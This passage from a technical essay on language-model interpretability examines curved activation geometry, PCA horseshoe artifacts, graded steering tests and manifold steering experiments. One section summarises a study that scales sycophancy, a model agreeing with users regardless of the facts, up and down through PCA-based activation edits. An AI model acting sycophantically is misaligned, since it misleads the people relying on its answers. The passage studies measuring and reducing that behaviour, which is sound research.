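Todd and colleagues also trained the model to move its activations closer to the ideal helix, without training it on the correct outputs. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But when they copied just the resulting helix positions into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from changes outside the helix's three dimensions.

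### How the curve forms during training

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, ICML 2026) followed a small model as it learned to predict line breaks in synthetic fixed-width text. The curve for the character count emerged during an abrupt change in training, at about the time the model began to predict breaks accurately.

Early in training, removing the count subspace had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, removing the subspace damaged the predictions more and more. This timing is evidence that the model uses the curve, although the curve's shape and the damage could both depend on something else the model learned at the same time.

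Chaudhari describes the change as a "saddle escape". At a saddle point, the loss is nearly flat in most directions but curves downwards in a few, so training can stall there before it speeds up. The evidence was a temporary direction of downward curvature and attention-weight changes confined to a few dimensions. Smaller initial weights delayed the transition.

### Horseshoes and phantom waves

The main objection to these plots is that PCA produces arches and waves from almost any smoothly ordered data. Inputs with similar values of the quantity tend to have similar activations, so the components that explain the most variance change slowly as the quantity increases. The first component rises throughout. The second rises and then falls, which keeps it uncorrelated with the first, and later components reverse direction more times. Plotting the first component against the second therefore gives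 an arch.

Suppose a large number of latents switch on one after another, at evenly spaced values, as a quantity t rises from 0 to 1, and stay on. Each has its own perpendicular decoder direction. The k-th principal component of the reconstructions then follows cos(kπt) and accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which gives 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. The first component orders every input by t, and plotting the second against the first produces an arch, even though no latent oscillates as t rises.

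In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) found this structure in votes from the US House of Representatives. Their model places each politician on a left–right line and treats each vote as a threshold on that line. They used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from distances between items, and reduced the influence of large distances. The real votes formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

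For a single evenly spaced line, their first component follows sin(3.67(t − ½)), which rises over most of the range but turns back slightly over the last 7% at each end. Ecologists see the same effect in species counts along gradients such as altitude or soil acidity. *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* distinguishes a horseshoe, whose ends draw together along the first axis, from an arch, whose ends don't. According to *LMdist*, both shapes misrepresent the distances between samples, so samples at opposite ends may look close in a plot but have little in common.

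A common explanation for horseshoe-shaped curves in PCA plots is that the distance between two samples levels off once they no longer overlap. But *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* reports horseshoes in simulated data whose distances don't level off, so this explanation is incomplete.

Neuroscientists have a related problem. Dyer and Kording discuss work by Shinn, who showed that smooth signals shifted relative to one another give wave-like components, which he called "phantom oscillations". *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows why, using neurons that all produce the same bump z(t) with different strengths aᵢ and small time shifts τᵢ. Neuron i's response is approximately

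aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

PCA then splits a single signal into two components, the bump and its slope z′, which goes up and then down. Tiles of equal width are also shifted copies of one bump, so latent PCA can produce waves from any regular tiling.

### Which findings survive the objection

The finding that the count's path bends still holds. PCA on activations rotates the data and drops dimensions, but it can't bend a straight line. Points on a line vary along only one principal component, and their average is also on the line. The threshold code produces an arch because its path turns at every threshold, but the arch doesn't imply a second quantity or a rotation.

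Another property that changes with the count could still contribute to the curve. In Gurnee and colleagues' data, only texts wrapped at 120 characters or more reach a count of 120, so higher counts come from wider texts. T-Tech avoided this by wrapping every text at 150 characters, and still found a curve. The chance that a line is about to end also rises with the count, and neither study's design removes this effect.

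The hill-shaped latents provide evidence that doesn't involve PCA. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent peaks mid-range only if the path bends or something else in the activation changes, so the peaks in Claude's crosscoder and in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs are evidence of a bend, unlike those in GPT-2's TopK SAEs.

In Claude, the cosine similarity between centred averages becomes negative as the counts get further apart and then positive again, whereas in the threshold code it stays negative. This ringing also isn't a by-product of plotting principal components, so it suggests that the model itself has packed the counts into a few dimensions, as Gurnee and colleagues propose.

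The interventions show that the model uses the subspace, but removing a subspace can't show the shape of the path inside it. The rotating attention heads are better evidence that the curvature matters. A direct test would remove only the component that best orders the counts and check whether positions along the remaining components still affect line breaks.

The evidence for a helix with a particular period is weaker. T-Tech notes that the period of about 155 characters in the stronger models matches the 150-character lines. But the threshold code would also pass the rotation test. Over the same range, its steps would all turn the same way around the centre, and its fitted period would be about 184 characters. A half-circle turns by 245° when the angle is measured around its average point. To check whether the period comes from the model or from PCA, a researcher could repeat PCA on counts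 1 to 75 and fit the components with a straight trend plus a wave whose centre and period are free. A helix in the model should keep roughly the same period, while waves produced by PCA should have a shorter period when the range is shorter.

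## Does moving along the direction change the output step by step?

A group coordinate can track a quantity exactly even if the model doesn't use that coordinate. Suppose a model stores a temperature t along two perpendicular directions, u and v, as tu + tv, but its later layers compute the output only from the component along u. A linear readout along v recovers t perfectly, because the components along u and v rise together on every natural input, but adding v to the activation doesn't change the output.

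Telling u and v apart takes an intervention. A graded test works like this:

1. Fix a direction of length one, using one set of inputs.
2. On new inputs, add the direction to the activation at a series of strengths, negative as well as positive, within the range of positions that natural inputs occupy.
3. At each strength, record the quantity that the model expresses, such as the year it names.
4. Do the same with random directions of equal length.

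Spearman's ρ between the edit's strength and the model's answer, computed separately for each input, measures how consistently the answer rises or falls as strength increases. The sign is right if positive strengths raise the answer on nearly every input. The range covers the strengths over which the answers keep changing and still make sense. To measure side effects, the researcher asks the model about other quantities during the same edit.

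Random directions matter because a high ρ is easy to get. If y is the expressed quantity and the push α is small, then

y(x + αu) ≈ y(x) + α(∇y · u)

so y rises or falls steadily along almost any direction. A direction that the model uses should have a large slope, ∇y · u, with the same sign on different inputs. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a slope about 1/64 of the steepest one. Random directions are therefore a lenient baseline, and directions fitted to other quantities are harder to beat.

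### Editing Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, ran an early test of this kind on four language models from 2023. Their definition compares three entities with quantities q_h > q_i > q_j. The representation is monotonic if one fixed vector u satisfies

x_h − x_j = α_hj u and x_i − x_j = α_ij u, with α_hj > α_ij > 0

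Taken literally, this puts every entity on one straight line, so two people's activations could differ only because of their birth years. Real activations differ in other ways too. The experiment tests the weaker claim that moving an activation along u changes the model's answers in order.

They chose six properties: birth year, death year, population, elevation, longitude and latitude. For each, they took 1,000 well-known entities and asked questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the model's layers. They paired each activation with the number the model gave, correct or not, which suits a test of what the model itself uses.

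Partial least squares (PLS) predicted these answers from a few components. In Llama 2 13B, the best R² for birth year was 0.91, with seven components, and four components reached 95% of that R². R² was 0.79 to 0.84 for four of the other properties, but only 0.43 for elevation. PCA needed many more components. According to Heinzerling and Inui, an earlier study that used PCA found subspaces of 50 to 100 dimensions, compared with 2 to 17 with PLS. When they shuffled the answers, neither method found a predictive subspace.

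The edits added each PLS component to the activations of 100 new entities at 80 strengths, spanning the range observed in the training data. Each edit covered five layers and up to four tokens around the name. The table shows some of the birth years Llama 2 13B gave for Popper, who was born in 1902. Strength 1 is the largest edit, and ρ is calculated across all strengths.

| PLS component | −1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | ρ |
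|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1815 | 1619 | 1882 | 1902 | 1902 | 1932 | 1941 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1940 | 1955 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 1880 | 1882 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1964 | 2012 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1906 | 1901 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 | 1929 | 0.39 |

Component 3 had a ρ of 0.72 and component 4 had a ρ of 0.97. The first component covaries most with the answers, but moving along the fifth changes the output in the most orderly way. A high ρ can hide irregularities. In the table, components 1 and 2 both have a ρ of about 0.9, even though component 1 jumps back to 1619 before returning to the nineteenth century and component 2 has no effect in the negative direction.

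The output can change unevenly even when ρ is nearly perfect. Without an edit, the model gave 40,000 as the population of Zittau, a German town. One small step along the top population component raised the answer to 10 million. The answer then stayed at 1.3 billion for several steps and at 7.5 billion for the rest, yet ρ was 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that tokenization and frequent numbers, such as the populations of China and the world, cause the jumps and plateaus.

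These plateaus don't establish that the model's internal scale has steps. The experiment recorded only the model's answer, which stays the same until another answer becomes more probable. The probabilities could still change smoothly during a plateau. Recording the probability of every candidate year would show whether they do.

Averaged over the 100 entities, ρ was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude, which wraps around at 180°. The linear readout was by far the worst for elevation, but edits controlled elevation better than almost any other quantity. How well a linear formula can read a quantity is therefore a poor guide to how well an edit can change it.

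The edits had large side effects. Those along the birth-year direction also changed the model's answers about death years, with a ρ of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since someone born later probably died later. But across all pairs of properties in Llama 2 13B, the average ρ was 0.58 for untargeted properties and 0.85 for targeted ones. (The 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the lower figures for longitude and population.) In Llama 2 7B, the averages were 0.53 and 0.65 respectively. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may represent these properties on a shared scale from small to large, which context converts into years or metres.

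The experiments didn't include edits along random directions, so the closest available control is the side effects of each edit on other properties. Compared with these side effects, a property's own direction has a clear advantage in the 13B model but only a slight one in the 7B model. The "birth year" direction makes most numbers larger, so its label may be too specific.

### Scaling sycophancy with PCA

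In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) apply a graded intervention to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. Sycophancy has no natural unit, but they wanted one setting that could both raise and lower it by degrees in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

They built 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts, all ending in "Answer: (A)". Option A is the answer the user favours in one prompt of each pair, and the answer the model gives when the user states no opinion in the other. For each pair, they took the difference between the two prompts' activations at one layer and subtracted the average difference μ. They then ran PCA on the results, keeping 100 components for Llama and Qwen and 150 for Gemma.

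To steer the model, they split each activation's offset from μ into the part inside this subspace, p, and the remainder, r. The edited activation is

μ + β²p + βr

A β of 1 leaves the model unchanged. The experiment used six values of β from 0.5 to 1.8 on three sets of questions, and each response was classed as honest, sycophantic or other. Spearman's ρ between β and the honesty rate averaged 0.92 over the nine combinations of model and question set. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect ordering of six values gives a ρ of 0.94, so the typical result is close to that. The largest changes from the unedited model averaged 13.5 to 18 percentage points. Two open-ended tests, each with 30 examples per model, gave an average ρ of 0.94.

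The best alternative, giving the model worked examples in the prompt, had an average ρ of 0.46. Adding a single steering vector averaged −0.12, which the team reads as a sign that this method often reverses the intended effect. However, they define the vector in their appendix so that positive strengths increase sycophancy, so a successful edit should produce a negative ρ with honesty. On one of Gemma's question sets, honesty fell from 83.6% at the most negative strength to 0.9% at the most positive. Even with the sign reversed, the method's average ρ is only 0.12, which is still weak.

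The control over sycophancy is monotonic, but it doesn't move all activations the same way along a direction. At β = 1.8, an activation 2 units along a component moves to about 6.5 and one at −2 moves to about −6.5, so inputs at opposite ends move further apart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't favour either end and that they know the effect on honesty only from the results. Subtracting μ also removes the average difference between sycophantic and honest prompts before PCA, so the components describe how the pairs vary around that average.

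The team multiplied each of the ten leading components by the matrix that turns activations into scores for output tokens, to see what the components contained. The positive ends gave high scores to words such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "fact". The negative ends gave high scores to "indeed", "truly" and "sure", but also to fragments of program code such as "MockMvc". The team concludes that the subspace mixes sycophancy with noise. Each component's sign is arbitrary, so grouping the ten positive ends together doesn't define one end of a scale.

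The result also depends heavily on the settings. When the team changed the exponent on β² to 1.5 or 2.5, the average ρ fell to 0.32 and 0.14 respectively. It was 0.18 with another layer and 0.09 with another number of components. The team compared these settings on the same questions used for the main result, so 0.92 may be optimistic. Their ablations didn't include a different subspace of similar size. In Llama, the chosen subspace held 57–61% of the squared length of the offsets from μ, while 100 random dimensions would hold about 2%, so a fair control would scale the leading components of ordinary activations.

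### Three ways to move a group

A researcher can adjust a group of SAE latents by raising one latent, pushing all of them along a fixed line, or following the path their activations take as the quantity changes. The earlier half-circle, with activations (cos θ, sin θ), shows how the results can differ.

Suppose the model's top output is the angle whose activation has the largest inner product with the current activation. The starting activation is (0, −1), which corresponds to −90°.

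- **Raising one latent.** Take a latent whose decoder direction is (1, 0), the middle of the range. Adding it with strength 1 gives (1, −1), which the model reads as −45°. With strength 3, the model reads −18°, and the vector is more than three times its natural length. The answer approaches 0° but can never pass it.
- **Pushing along a line.** The line from (0, −1) to (0, 1) runs through the origin. The model's answer stays at −90° until then and switches to 90° straight after. At the origin, all angles are equally likely.
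- **Following the curve.** The answer passes through every angle in order, and the vector keeps its length.

Even if the representations lie on an arc shorter than 180°, a straight line between its ends would pass through every angle in order, although the vector would shrink on the way. Successful steering along a straight line is therefore weak evidence that the representations themselves lie on one.

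The four readings of a group predict different results:

| Reading | Raise one latent | Push along a fixed line | Follow the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate concepts that co-occur | Brings out that latent's concept | Brings out several concepts, with no ordered middle | Passes through mixtures, with no gain over the line |
| One straight direction | Changes the amount, but a tile only pulls it towards its own level | Changes the amount in order over the whole range | Same as the line |
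| One curved path | Pulls the amount towards the latent's own level, then mostly adds length | Reaches the right end, but may skip the middle | Gives every level in order |
| Redundant copies | Has the same effect for any copy | Same as raising one copy by the combined amount | Same as the line |

Comparing movement along the line with movement along the path can distinguish a straight tiling from a curved one. Raising a single latent alone can't, because it pulls the answer towards that latent's own level whether the tiling is straight or curved.

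### Experiments on straight and curved steering

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) make the fullest comparison in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?" At layer 28, they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in a 64-dimensional PCA space. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points between two answers, along either the curve or a straight line.

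Along the curve, probability moved between neighbouring answers, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the line, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, which the team calls teleportation. Near the middle of some lines, unrelated tokens became more likely than any of the possible answers. The half-circle behaves the same way.

To quantify this, they fitted a second curve through the model's unedited output probabilities. They measured the distance from each edited output p to the nearest point q on that curve as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), then averaged over the path. The last two columns come from a separate comparison without edits and give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

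| Task | Output error, straight | Output error, curved | Distance correlation, straight | Distance correlation, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

Part of this advantage arises because the curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight line uses only the averages for Monday and Thursday. Steering along short straight segments through the same four averages would show how much the curve's smoothness adds. Bhalla and colleagues followed such a route in their earlier steering between centroids, and the outputs changed smoothly.

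A reverse experiment partly answers this objection. Wurgaft and colleagues started from the natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found lay closer to the fitted curve than the straight line did. For weekdays, the R² with the curve was 0.77, against 0.42 for the line. For ages, it was 0.47 against 0.24, so the match was loose.

Ages matter most here because they are an open-ended quantity. Bhalla and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, describe age in Llama-3.1-8B as a line, meaning a path with two ends rather than a loop. Wurgaft and colleagues show that this path is far from straight, at least in layer 28. That layer is near the end of the model's 32, so its activations may partly encode the answer's token as well as the age.

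The same contrast appeared in a small video model that predicts how a car moves in a valley. Along the straight line between two positions, the car in the decoded images was blurred or ambiguously placed, then jumped to the end position. Along the curve, it moved smoothly up the hill. In both settings, the model's output directly shows the quantity being varied. Wurgaft and colleagues note that they haven't tested abstract traits such as sycophancy and that they needed labels to fit the curve.

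*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) shows that steering a model in a straight line can produce the right average prediction but the wrong spread. The experiment steered a model from predictions centred on 300 towards predictions centred on 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. When straight-line steering brought the centre to 500, the predictions were spread much too widely. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100, a difference that measuring only the average would miss.

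A curved method seems to help more when the path of the activations bends more. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that, in two small language models, its method works best where that path is strongly curved. This fits the half-circle, where a straight line fails only once the arc is long enough.

Adding a fixed steering vector can also move behaviour the wrong way. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report that the standard vector, an average difference between contrasting prompts, does this on many inputs. They computed the matrix of second derivatives of a behavioural loss with respect to the steering vector. Its leading eigenvectors are directions in which tiny changes have large and erratic effects. Steering along them reversed the intended behaviour in 53–100% of cases, depending on the condition. A direction with no consistent sign would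 do so about half the time, so only the upper part of this range indicates a systematic reversal. Removing these directions from the steering vector improved open-ended generation in all 25 conditions.

### The missing test on SAE groups

None of these language-model experiments steers with a group of SAE latents. Bhalla and colleagues argue that raising one latent often works badly because the latent covers only part of a curved path, so the edit pushes the activation off that path. This is a plausible explanation for earlier failures, but they steered with labelled averages and PCA rather than SAE latents. No published experiment seems to use the same group of SAE latents to compare steering with one latent, along a straight line and along a curved path for a graded quantity in a language model.

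The closest case is *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026), which corrects the timing of an oscillating fluid flow in a neural network that predicts the flow. The method selects pairs of latents that oscillate together and rotates their values, moving each pair along a circle. On one measure of improvement in the predicted velocity, rotation achieved 26.1% with SAE latents, 16.0% with principal components and 4.1% with raw activations. Only the SAE version brought the flow closer to the target than it was without steering. This supports moving latents jointly, but the comparison is between sets of coordinates, and the quantity being steered, timing, is periodic.

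For a temperature group in Llama-3.1-8B, a researcher could build all three edits from the same latents. Let z̄(t) hold the group's average latent values at temperature t, let t₀ be the prompt's own temperature, and let D hold the decoder directions. The edits add these vectors to the activation:

- **One latent:** δ times that latent's decoder direction.
- **A line:** α · D(z̄(100) − z̄(20)), for temperatures in Fahrenheit.
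- **The path:** D(z̄(t) − z̄(t₀)), as t moves through the range.

All three leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so a poor reconstruction can't explain a failure. The line and the path should start and end at the same points. The averages should leave out some temperatures so that the path has to interpolate. The researcher then adds "which is" to the prompt and, at each step, records the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" and the model's answers about unrelated quantities. Random groups of latents with similar firing rates and edits of equal length provide the baseline.

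If the line and the path give the same orderly sequence of outputs, the group behaves like a straight direction, or one that bends too little to matter. If only the path does, the group describes a curve. If both fail but steering with the full activations works, the group could order every input correctly but lack the part of the activation that the model uses.
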